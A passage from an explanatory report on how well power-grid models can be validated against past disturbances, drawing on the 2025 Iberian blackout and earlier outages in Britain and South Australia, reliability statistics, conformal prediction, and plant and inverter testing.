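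Before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, there was no similar event to test a model against. Rouco Rodríguez (2025), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, notes that the serious Spanish incidents of 1977, 1987 and 1994 did not black out the whole peninsula. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the 2025 event as the first in continental Europe in which a cascade of generator trips and rising voltage led to a blackout.

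Shortly after 11:00, two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected while transmission voltage was within its limits, which may have been a smaller-scale warning. Red Eléctrica infers that their tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage ratio, had not kept up with a voltage rise of about 30 kilovolts, and calls the episode a prelude to what may have happened later at power plants. But the transformers' owner attributed the disconnections to low voltage, according to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025).

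Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon nothing indicated what was coming. EPRI disagrees about the morning as a whole, because voltage had swung widely and entered the emergency range in several places, which it regards as a precursor of instability. A section of the panel's report, reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), states that none of the earlier oscillations met Europe's formal criteria for incidents. Even the final overvoltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the threshold was 30 seconds.

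### Disputed causes

Red Eléctrica and the utilities agree that the voltage rose but disagree about who should have prevented it. Red Eléctrica blames conventional generators for absorbing too little reactive power and several renewable plants for disconnecting at voltages they should have tolerated. The utilities' association, aelēc, citing a study it commissioned, blames Red Eléctrica for keeping too little capacity to absorb reactive power and for managing the grid badly, according to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025). In June 2026 aelēc's president repeated the charge, citing the year's lowest level of synchronous generation and earlier warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

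In terms of the invented example, the utilities argue that n was too small and Red Eléctrica argues that K was. Both can be right, since the rise in voltage depends on the product of n and K, and one generator's underperformance matters more when there are fewer generators. The Spanish government's committee found too little dynamic voltage control and also questioned some of the trips. The ENTSO-E panel found that some generators had deviated from the requirements and that the requirements themselves were weak, but it named no single root cause. Its mandate excluded legal liability, which is still in dispute. Europa Press' *Sánchez atribuye el apagón a una sobretensión* (2026) reports the prime minister saying in November 2026 that Repsol had filed a complaint against other energy companies that day.

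Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the blackout directly to overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. This is the most useful description for model builders. Engineers had studied oscillations for years and understood voltage control well, but anyone who studied the damping procedure only for its effect on oscillations would have concluded that it was safe.

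### What reconstruction could and could not recover

The Granada trip shows how one unrecorded number, in this case a transformer's ratio, can leave the cause of a trip uncertain. Red Eléctrica measured about 418 kilovolts on the transmission side of the transformer, well within limits. The owner reported that a relay on the other side, where the nominal voltage is 220 kilovolts, measured 243 and tripped correctly at its threshold of 242.5. At the transformer's nominal ratio, 418 kilovolts corresponds to only 230. A tap setting about 6 per cent from nominal would explain the difference, but the owner told the government's committee that it did not know the ratio at the time. Other recordings from the site showed no voltage above 1.08 times nominal, or about 238 kilovolts, so the committee thought the relay might have tripped too early.

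On an ordinary day, a 6 per cent error in this ratio might not matter, because the voltage would be far from the relay's threshold. An engineer reconstructing the blackout has to choose a value, and the choice determines whether the first large trip happens in the simulation. Choosing a value because it produces the trip would not show that the value is correct.

The gap was larger for the third group of trips. Red Eléctrica could identify 834 megawatts of lost generation, but the rate at which frequency fell implied about 1,150. The ENTSO-E panel put the loss at 928. Small rooftop systems, which the operator could not observe, probably account for some of the difference. Fault records were missing for some plants, so the panel could not determine why they tripped, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

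Despite these gaps, the analysts could answer some questions. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism, although many commentators had blamed a lack of inertia. The panel didn't need to know the exact order of every trip to reach this conclusion. More inertia slows the fall in frequency, but it absorbs no reactive power, so it would not have removed the cause of the trips.

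Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism in a simulation of a synthetic grid with 2,000 buses, not the Iberian grid itself. Falling output at fixed power factor raised the voltage, and a plant tripped. That plant then stopped absorbing reactive power, which tripped others. Their result shows that known physics is enough to produce such a cascade, but it does not show that a model of the Spanish grid built on 27 April would have predicted one.

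### Three ways for failures to combine

A compound event is a disturbance in which another failure occurs before the grid has recovered from an earlier one. Failures can combine by coincidence, through a common cause, or in a sequence where one changes how the grid responds to the next. The expected frequency of compound events depends strongly on how the failures combine.

If failures A and B are independent, the probability of both is the product

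P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two independent failures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given hour, they will coincide in about one hour in a million, or once every 114 years on average.

Now suppose both failures happen only in storms. Storms occupy 1 per cent of hours, and in a stormy hour each failure has a 10 per cent chance. Each still occurs in one hour in 1,000, so the record of single failures looks the same as before. But the probability of both in the same hour is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is about once every 14 months.

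In a sequence, A changes the grid so that B becomes more likely:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If failure A reliably pushes voltage past the threshold that triggers failure B, P(B | A) is close to 1, and the two occur together about as often as A occurs. P(B | A) also depends on operating conditions. In the invented example, it is 0 with 20 voltage-controlling generators and 1 with two.

Grid operators work to the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Red Eléctrica describes the blackout as going beyond this criterion and lists 18 circumstances, numbering some of the failures up to N-12. According to the same report, each disconnection raised the voltage and so caused others, which means that most of the entries after Granada are consequences of earlier ones. Twelve independent failures, each with a 1 per cent chance in the same hour, would coincide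 with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, but predicting this blackout required simulating only one or two trips under that morning's operating conditions, with the right relay settings and a realistic response from the generators.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52. Relays cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, as they do in most lightning strikes. National Grid ESO, which then operated the British grid, set out what followed in its technical report of September 2019:

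| Generation lost | MW |
|---|---|
| Small generators that detected a sudden shift in voltage angle | about 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 |
| Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station | 244 |
| Small generators that detected a rapid change in frequency | about 350 |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford, about a minute later | 210 |

The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. Losing either Hornsea or the whole of Little Barford would have been within that limit. The first four losses came to 1,481 megawatts and took frequency down to 49.1 hertz. Frequency had begun to recover when the gas turbine tripped. It then fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic relays disconnected about a million customers.

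National Grid ESO described the failures at Hornsea and Little Barford as independent of each other but each associated with the lightning strike. In the terms used here, they had a common cause. The loss of 350 megawatts of small generators was part of a sequence, because those generators reacted to the fall in frequency that the other losses had produced. A study that removed one power station at a time would have found the grid secure. To find this event, the study would have had to simulate the lightning fault and include both Hornsea's voltage controls, which became unstable, and the relays on small generators.

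UKERC draws a parallel with Spain, because operators in both countries had planned around a promised response. One lesson from 2019 was to check more closely whether companies delivered the services they had contracted to provide.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

South Australia's blackout is a purer example of a failure caused by a sequence of disturbances. Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, causing faults that produced six voltage dips in about two minutes. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) found in its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), that the wind farms rode through the early dips. But most of those affected had a protection setting that limited how many dips a turbine would ride through within two minutes. When the count reached the limit, the turbines cut their output. Nine wind farms reduced generation by 456 megawatts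 in under seven seconds.

The main interconnector from the neighbouring state of Victoria then had to carry the difference. It overloaded until its protection disconnected it. This left South Australia with far too little generation, and the whole state lost power.

The wind farms had to meet standards for riding through faults, and they rode through each of the early ones. AEMO did not know about their limit on repeated dips, which was missing from the models it had received. Because the limit took effect only after repeated dips, recordings of isolated faults could not have revealed it. The same was true eight years later of the data centres in Virginia that counted dips. The limit was a setting that was simple to change, and the owners changed it soon after AEMO learned about it.

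### How many combinations there are

The record of past events can cover hardly any of the possible combinations. With N components, the number of different pairs is N(N − 1)/2 and the number of triples is N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6. For a grid with 10,000 components, this gives

| Simultaneous failures | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 50 million |
| 3 | about 167 billion |

At Wu's figure of 10 to 15 disturbances a year, the western North American grid has 200 to 300 in two decades. Even if each were a different pair of failures, they would cover only about 0.0006 per cent of the pairs, and most involve a single failure. The table also leaves out the operating regime, which mattered in Spain, and the order and timing of the failures, although the order and timing of the dips mattered in South Australia.

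Many engineers would reply that this count proves little, because most combinations are harmless. If a transformer fails in Lisbon and a generator fails in Warsaw, the two failures hardly affect each other. The grid's response is close to the sum of its responses to each failure alone, which engineers can study separately. They can also use physics to find the combinations whose failures do interact, and simulate only those.

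A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose each component interacts strongly with 50 others. That gives 250,000 interacting pairs and about 12 million triples in which one component interacts with both others. If each simulation takes a minute, a thousand processors could run these pairs in about four hours and these triples in eight or nine days. All 167 billion possible triples would take more than 300 years.

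Engineers already screen combinations in this way. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) considered every way a set of European regions might separate from one another, for each hour of simulated future years. It first calculated how fast frequency would start to fall or rise in each separated area, from the area's inertia and power imbalance, and compared the result with a limit of 1 hertz per second. On a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, frequency changes that fast if the imbalance is 16 per cent of the generating capacity online. If the constant is 2 seconds, an imbalance of 8 per cent is enough. The engineers then ran fuller simulations, partly because an area that passes this quick test may still black out if its frequency later leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 hertz.

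Screening has a weakness because engineers need a model to decide which components interact. The plants that tripped in Granada, Badajoz and Segovia are hundreds of kilometres apart, and on a day with ample voltage control an engineer could reasonably have treated them as separate. On 28 April they disconnected within 21 seconds as voltage rose. A screen based on line overloads or frequency would not have linked them, because the first trips came from high voltage inside the plants. A list of interacting pairs is therefore valid only for the operating conditions and mechanisms that engineers considered when they made it.

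Albustami and Taha designed a screen for this mechanism. For each possible event, their method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time the relay takes to act, and predicts which plants will trip next. If a relay's setting is unknown, the method uses a range of values. It also reports when the data are too poor to call a plant safe. On four standard test grids and the 2,000-bus grid, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within that time, and none of the plants it declared safe then tripped.

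This is strong evidence that fast screening can find the dangerous cases in a model. But Albustami and Taha checked the screen against detailed simulations, not recordings of real cascades, so their check would not reveal a relay missing from both the screen and the simulations. They also exclude line overloads, ordinary voltage collapse and cascades driven only by frequency. An operator would need other screens for those, and had no reason to build this one until somebody recognised the mechanism. In South Australia, no screen that used the available models could have found the limit on repeated dips.

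### Comparing cascade models with real outages

Some researchers try to predict how often cascades of different sizes occur instead of predicting a particular one, so they can compare a model with years of outage statistics. In *Validating OPA with WECC Data* (2013), Carreras, Newman and colleagues did this for the western North American grid. Their model, OPA, starts with random line failures, recalculates the flows, and lets overloaded lines fail in turn. Over simulated years, it also strengthens the parts of the grid involved in blackouts. The researchers set its parameters from data on the western grid, ran it on a network with 1,553 buses, and found broad agreement with the historical statistics, including the distribution of blackout sizes.

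That is useful for estimating how often large blackouts occur relative to small ones, but it is weaker evidence about any specific combination of failures, because models with different mechanisms can produce similar distributions of sizes. The parameters and the statistics also came from the same grid. In 2016, an IEEE working group led by Bialek reviewed the wider field in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* and concluded that cascade models were difficult to verify and that researchers needed better test cases.

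OPA calculates flows with a simplified method that holds voltage constant everywhere and leaves out reactive power. It can still match the sizes of past western blackouts, but no setting of its parameters would make it produce a cascade like the one in Spain.

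## How much assurance a record of past events can give

A grid has far more possible combinations of failures than recorded disturbances, so anyone who relies on a model has to generalise from a few events. We can treat each recorded disturbance as a trial, in which the model succeeds if it predicts the response accurately enough for its purpose. If it has succeeded in all n trials, statistics can estimate how often it might fail in future ones.

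### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one disturbance. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention rules out any p that would produce such an unbroken run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
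|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many events. A single failure in 30 events raises the bound from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A model with five successes may be excellent, but a model that fails 45 per cent of the time would also get five right in a row about once in twenty attempts. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian estimate for an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it fails is therefore one in seven after five successes and one in 32 after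 thirty.

### How many checks the rules produce

In the United States, the NERC standard MOD-033-3 governs checks of system models. It took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Planning authorities must still check their dynamic models against a local disturbance at least once every 24 calendar months, according to the federal regulator FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). If none occurs in that time, they use the next one that does, under the draft text in NERC's *MOD-033-3* (2025).

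A planner who does the minimum collects five checks in ten years and thirty in sixty. At that pace, reaching a bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate would take 60,000 years. Checking every disturbance would still take 2,000 to 3,000 years, based on Wu's figure of 10 to 15 a year for the western grid. The standard is meant to keep models accurate, not to establish a failure rate.

Checking a model against one disturbance can involve a lot of data. If 100 PMUs each take 30 samples a second for 40 seconds, they record 120,000 values of every quantity they measure. Having so many samples reduces the effect of measurement noise and helps to determine parameters. But they all come from one fault, under one set of operating conditions, with one version of each plant's software, so they count as one trial of how the model handles disturbances.

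A disturbance also tests many plant models at once, which is worth more than a single trial if the question is how many of those models are accurate. The outcomes are still related, because every plant responds to the same fault. When m outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 plants and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five.

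The choice of event matters as much as the number. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), which accompanied the draft, recommends events with load conditions unlike those in earlier checks and with both low and high output from inverter-based resources. But it leaves the choice to the planner, who can comply by checking an easy, familiar disturbance every two years. In comments that NERC collected on the draft, a group of grid operators supported the 24-month interval but objected that the rule gave planners no incentive to pick the most relevant event. The planner also decides what counts as a match, and may plot the simulated and recorded curves together and judge by eye whether they are similar.

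### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software whose failure could kill people. Civil aircraft, for example, had a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They asked how much testing could show that a system met such a target. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior information, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

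t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has even odds of working for another 1,000. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it would first need a billion hours of testing. By the same formula, an operator's model that has gone ten years without a serious misprediction has a 91 per cent chance of going another year without one and a 50 per cent chance of going another ten.

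Other evidence, including good design practice and experience with similar products, can raise these figures, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it helped only modestly because each kind has its own gaps. For instance, experience with similar products supports a claim about a new one only if the new one belongs to the same population. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Planners have the same difficulty when a plant's owner installs new firmware.

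Littlewood and Strigini looked back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and judged the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but confidence then depended on whether the test set-up was trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no system can be shown to be better than some fixed figure. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Simulating 30,000 grid disturbances overnight is easy, but it only tests a controller or an operating plan against the model. It doesn't add to the number of times the model has correctly predicted the grid's behavior.

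### When past events stop representing future ones

The zero-failure bound depends on three assumptions that often fail on a grid: the events are independent, future events come from the same distribution as past ones, and engineers made each prediction before tuning the model to the outcome.

Events are not independent when the same few kinds of disturbance recur. Suppose a record of 30 events contains only six kinds, and the model always gets every event of one kind right or every one wrong. Then n is effectively 6, and the bound is 39 per cent instead of 9.5. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly affected cautious reliability estimates. In an example about a nuclear reactor's protection system, *Demonstrating Software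 Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds prior beliefs under which confidence stays the same however many tests the system passes.

The assumption about the distribution is harder to satisfy, because new equipment replaces old and engineers repair whatever the last disturbance exposed. The wind farms' limit on voltage dips in South Australia and the inverter firmware in Texas were both changed after disturbances revealed them. Older reporting criteria in a document from NAESB, an energy-industry standards body, generally required a report if a disturbance had led to changes in equipment or procedures to prevent a recurrence. The grid therefore tends to have changed most after the best-documented disturbances.

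Repairs improve the grid but also change what we can learn from its record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers find and remove frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only a long period of successful operation afterwards can show that it did not.

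Severe events are rare, so a good overall record may contain hardly any. If a model has succeeded on 300 disturbances and three of them were severe, the bound is 1 per cent for disturbances in general but 63 per cent for severe ones. For a kind of disturbance that has never occurred, the bound is 100 per cent.

A calibrated model matches the events used to calibrate it almost automatically, so only held-out events count towards n. A similar but less obvious problem affects comparisons of steady voltages and flows. Planners often take the "real" values from a state estimator, software that cleans up noisy measurements by fitting them to a model of the network. NERC warns that if the estimator uses the model being tested, that model can look more accurate than it is.

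Evidence from before a change still has some value if there is good reason to think conditions have not become worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much in an invented example about an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle had completed 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure and was now to drive in summer. The assessor was 90 per cent confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter and 80 per cent confident, for each season separately, that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Under the least favourable assumptions consistent with these beliefs, the 1,000 winter scenarios gave about as much assurance as 120 summer ones. More winter driving added little, because the assessor would still be unsure whether summer was more dangerous.

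A planner could make a similar argument after a well-understood repair. That argument would have been hard to make for Spain on the morning of the blackout, when so few generators were controlling voltage. The vehicle's software is also fixed in the example, and updates are left to future work. On a grid, the software is often what has changed.

### What conformal prediction needs

Conformal prediction puts an error range around the output of any model. It is attractive for grids because its guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version. The engineer calculates the size of the model's error on each of n held-out events and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a range that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the engineer uses the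 error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin on either side of the next prediction.

Suppose a model's errors in predicting the lowest frequency in five past events were 3, 5, 8, 11 and 20 millihertz. If the next event is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to fall in any of six places in the order, and only in the last is it larger than 20. A margin of 20 millihertz therefore has at least a five in six (83 per cent) chance of being enough. Five events cannot support a higher figure. For a 95 per cent range, the method would need the sixth smallest past error, but there are only five, so it returns an infinite range. A finite range takes at least 19 events at 95 per cent and 9,999 at 99.99 per cent.

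The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the past and future events is equally probable. Independent events from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but events recorded while inverters gradually replace spinning generators are not, because the later events differ systematically from the earlier ones. In records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that ranges meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time contained it much less often over a long stretch.

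They also proved how much of the guarantee survives. With all past events weighted equally, the loss in coverage is at most

(d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

where dᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if the new event swapped places with event i. If every dᵢ is 0.1, the guarantee for five events falls from 83 per cent to 75. If every dᵢ is 1, as it may be for a novel contingency, it falls to zero.

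An engineer can reduce the loss by giving recent events more weight, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this shrinks the effective sample size. If each of the five events counts half as much as the one after it, the guaranteed coverage of a finite range is at most 66 per cent, before subtracting any loss from change. The engineer also has to know roughly how large each dᵢ is. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), no method can guarantee coverage under an arbitrary new distribution, and estimating such distances without knowing the distributions is impractical.

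A guarantee calibrated on past conditions can fail badly when conditions change. Control rooms use quick approximations to decide which possible line failures to leave out of detailed studies. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) used past operating conditions on simulated grids to calibrate a rule for skipping failures, so that at most 15 per cent of the skipped failures would overload a line. When conditions became more stressed, the rule stayed within that limit on one test grid, but on two others between 50 and 86 per cent of the skipped failures caused overloads.

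Manoharan's remedy was to draw a new random sample of possible failures under the current conditions, run a full power-flow calculation on each, and recalibrate the rule every time. This kept the rate within the limit on all three grids, because the sample came from the same conditions as the failures it had to represent. However, the full calculation is itself a model, and the method assumes its results are true. That model can't be checked in the same way, because nobody can draw a random sample of tomorrow's real disturbances.

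### Confirmation and verification

Before most of this statistical work, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made a more general philosophical argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Such proof is possible only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where every relevant fact is fixed in advance. A groundwater model is open because it needs inputs that nobody has measured completely and relies on additional assumptions that may not hold in the next case.

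Their second reason is that different models can give the same output, as models A and B did in the frequency example. To conclude that a model is true because its predictions came true is therefore a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent. (If a line trips, the lights flicker; the lights flickered; but something else may have caused it.)

Successful predictions can still confirm a model, meaning they make it more probable. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of successes. Oreskes and colleagues preferred to describe a model's fit as good, fair or poor, because words like "verified" discourage further questions.

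The grid industry uses "verification" and "validation" differently. Under the definitions that FERC approved in February 2026, model validation means comparing simulations with measurements, and model verification means reviewing design and settings documents to confirm that the model's structure and parameters represent the equipment. Neither definition implies that the model is true, so the philosophical objection does not apply to them directly, but it does apply when a planner takes "verified and validated" to mean that the model will predict next year's disturbances correctly.

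A grid is also less open than an aquifer, because people designed every generator and relay, and in principle somebody could look up each setting. But the weather, customers' behaviour and the combination of equipment in service remain open, and the people who know the settings work for hundreds of different companies.

### What known physics adds

Grid engineers can reasonably object that the zero-failure bound treats the model as a black box with n correct predictions. A real grid model contains Kirchhoff's laws for currents and voltages and Newton's laws for rotors, which countless tests in laboratories and machines have confirmed. An engineer who predicts that frequency will fall after a large power station trips is relying on these laws rather than on five past examples. The laws also hold for combinations of failures that have never occurred, which is how the ENTSO-E panel could conclude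 that Spain would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

In Bayesian terms, the engineer starts with strong prior knowledge. If physics justifies as much confidence as 1,000 earlier successes, five more hardly matter, and the low figures for five events are irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can support strong claims, but only if those beliefs have a scientific basis. The strength of the claims therefore depends on which parts of the model have such a basis.

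| Part of the model | What physics settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers | how voltage, current and power are related | which lines are in service, transformer tap positions |
| Generators | how a power imbalance changes rotor speed | which units are running, control gains, deadbands, operating modes |
| Inverter-based resources | the circuits, and how much current the components can carry | control software, trip settings |
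| Load | how a motor slows and stalls at low voltage | the mix of devices, when customers' equipment disconnects |

The right-hand column contains most of the errors behind the failed predictions described so far. These errors involve numbers and rules that people chose and that physics does not determine. For example, a relay can be set to trip at 1.10 or 1.20 times normal voltage, and a data centre may or may not count voltage dips.

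Physics also supports extrapolation best where behaviour changes smoothly. If a transformer behaves as predicted at two loads, an engineer can be fairly confident about the loads in between. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software doesn't allow this confidence, because a tiny change in its input can produce a completely different output. Where the equations are approximations, engineers can at least use physics to judge when they stop being valid. An engineer who knows what a phasor model omits has reason to distrust it near fast inverter controls, even if it has matched every recording.

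One wrong setting can make a prediction fail, even when the rest of the model is as well established as Kirchhoff's laws. Suppose the course of a cascade depends on 40 relay and control settings, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being correct in the model. The chance that all 40 are correct is then only about 45 per cent. In NERC's survey of 150 plants, fewer than half of the models had the right strength of frequency response. Many wrong settings are harmless in any given event, so these figures do not mean that most predictions fail.

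### Why a mismatch counts for more than a match

Oreskes and colleagues observe that a model that fails to reproduce a recorded disturbance has something wrong in it, but a model that succeeds may also be wrong. A mismatch can be much stronger evidence than a match. Suppose an accurate model matches 95 per cent of ordinary disturbances, missing the rest because of poor data, and a flawed model matches 80 per cent. If an engineer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be accurate or flawed, one match multiplies the odds that it is accurate by 0.95/0.80, which raises the probability from 50 to 54 per cent. One mismatch would instead multiply the odds by 0.05/0.20, lowering the probability from 50 to 20 per cent.

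Ten matches in a row would raise the probability to 85 per cent, and one mismatch after them would bring it back down to 58. A match on a harder test is stronger evidence. If the flawed model would match some unusual disturbance only 30 per cent of the time, one match on that disturbance would raise the probability from 50 to 76 per cent, a larger increase than five ordinary matches would give.

A mismatch between a simulation and the recorded event doesn't show what is wrong, because the simulation depends on many assumptions besides the model. The engineer may have started it from the wrong operating condition, or an instrument may have failed. In the 2016 calibration exercise, the true parameters fitted two of the gas plant's events worse than the faulty ones did. Engineers therefore have good reason to check the data before blaming the model, but they can also easily blame the data when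 the model is wrong.

Recalibration can weaken a refutation even more. In a 2007 order quoted by NERC, FERC directed that if a simulation of a real event is not accurate enough, "the model shall be modified to achieve the necessary accuracy". This is sensible maintenance, but if engineers can adjust parameters until the simulated and recorded curves agree, a flawed model will match nearly as often as an accurate one. The ratio between the two probabilities is then close to 1, so the match is hardly evidence that the model is accurate. Oreskes and colleagues use the term "forced empirical adequacy" for a model that fits the data because its users keep changing it to fit.

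Engineers can preserve the evidence by recording each prediction before they repair the model. Suppose a model mispredicts three of ten disturbances and its owners retune it each time until it matches. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 26 per cent if they count ten matches, but 61 per cent if they count the original predictions. The repaired model may well be better than the old one, but only later disturbances can test its predictions.

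## Other evidence, and models that state their own uncertainty

Engineers can learn more about a grid without waiting for another disturbance. They can test a power station, subject an inverter to severe faults in a laboratory, or obtain the software that runs inside it. This evidence can extend a model's validity domain, the range of conditions over which there is reason to trust it, to behaviour that no disturbance recording contains. Engineers can represent the remaining unknowns in the model as ranges instead of single values.

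### Staged tests at power stations

In a staged test, engineers change one thing at a power station and record the response. In an exciter step test, they shift the voltage regulator's target slightly and watch how the generator's voltage follows, which helps them determine the regulator's gain and time constants. In a load rejection test, they disconnect a generator running at low output, and the power that had been going to the grid speeds up the rotor instead. At 10 per cent output, a generator with an inertia constant of 4 seconds initially speeds up by 0.75 hertz per second. Little else affects that initial rate, so engineers can calculate inertia directly from it.

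Staged tests can also reach limits that ordinary disturbances don't. NERC's 2018 testing guideline includes tests of the limiters that keep a generator's field current from going too high or too low. Engineers can temporarily move the limit so the generator reaches it at a safe output. They still have to confirm the normal setting afterwards.

The need to keep staff and equipment safe limits the tests engineers can run, and owners lose revenue while a generator is offline. Many tests also cover only one operating point. If a generator normally runs near full output, the guideline suggests testing its governor at 80 to 90 per cent of that output, so that power has room to rise. Engineers therefore learn little from a staged test about how the plant would respond to a nearby short circuit, and nothing about the effect of later changes to the plant.

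The tests are most valuable for finding structural errors. After the 1996 outages, western utilities had to test their generators. Kosterev, Yang and Etingov (2013), in *Power Plant Model Validation and Performance Monitoring*, report that the vast majority of the models needed revision and that some had the wrong structure. They recommend starting with a thorough baseline test, then using disturbance recordings to keep the model up to date.

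A test can still produce a wrong model. Two consultants tested the same power plant and produced different models, and Bonneville found that neither matched a PMU recording.

### Where the Bonneville figure comes from

Bonneville's figure, that 60 to 70 per cent of plant models failed to match recorded disturbances, seems to come from the same 2013 slides. Those slides add that the models failed "even after the baseline test was performed", which makes the claim stronger than in some later versions. Two earlier sets of Bonneville slides, Yang and Kosterev's *Performance Monitoring and Model Validation of Power Plants* (2009) and Kosterev's *Performance Monitoring and Model Validation of Power Plants Leveraging Synchrophasors* (2010), describe bad models and their causes but give no percentage. Silverstein and colleagues, who included Kosterev, repeated the figure in 2015 and cited the 2013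 slides. The GE-led slides of 2019 by Wang and colleagues repeat it too, so the three mentions count as one piece of evidence.

The 2013 slides do not give the number of plants, the way Bonneville chose them or the closeness required for a match. Bonneville had recorders at 18 sites in 2009. If the figure came from 18 plants with 12 mismatches, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate would be 41 to 87 per cent. The figure is best read as experienced engineers' judgement that a tested model was often wrong.

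The figure may be too pessimistic for newer power stations. Kosterev and colleagues found that plants with modern digital controls had good models that stayed accurate, while plants with old analogue controls had most of the errors and tended to change over time. The figure also predates most of today's solar and battery plants.

A plant may change after it is tested, as the one that Lesieutre analysed apparently did, so a mismatch does not always mean that the test was poor. In one case, the controller's status signal was normal, and staff found an internal failure only after PMU data prompted an inspection.

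### Factory tests and the manufacturer's own code

Staged tests are less informative for inverter-based resources. In *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*, Quint, Bauer and colleagues explain that tests at a solar or wind plant normally use small disturbances. These are generally enough to check the controller that coordinates the whole plant, but they don't trigger an inverter's response to a severe fault.

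Manufacturers can trigger that response in a factory. In a type test, they apply a series of voltage dips to a prototype inverter and compare its output with an EMT model. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect a real controller to a simulation of the equipment and grid around it, so they can try faults too dangerous or expensive to create for real. Both kinds of test can show how a particular inverter with particular software reacts to a deep dip. They don't show which settings somebody later installs in the field, how the relays on the plant's feeders behave, or how hundreds of inverters interact. The hardware-in-the-loop test also still depends on a model of the grid.

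Some manufacturers build the inverter's actual control code into an EMT model, which removes most of the guesswork about the control structure. Quint and colleagues count these "real code" models among the most accurate, but warn that the hardware part of the model and its connection to the code still need checking. A planner may receive such a model as a black box and be unable to read the code, but can still simulate dips of any depth to find out when the software disconnects the plant.

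Models of the whole grid often omit the code. According to NERC's guideline, models covering an entire North American interconnection exclude proprietary components, so planners substitute generic ones. Developers may also change settings while commissioning a plant without updating the model they submitted earlier. When California's grid operator reviewed a first batch of 109 models, it found only six acceptable.

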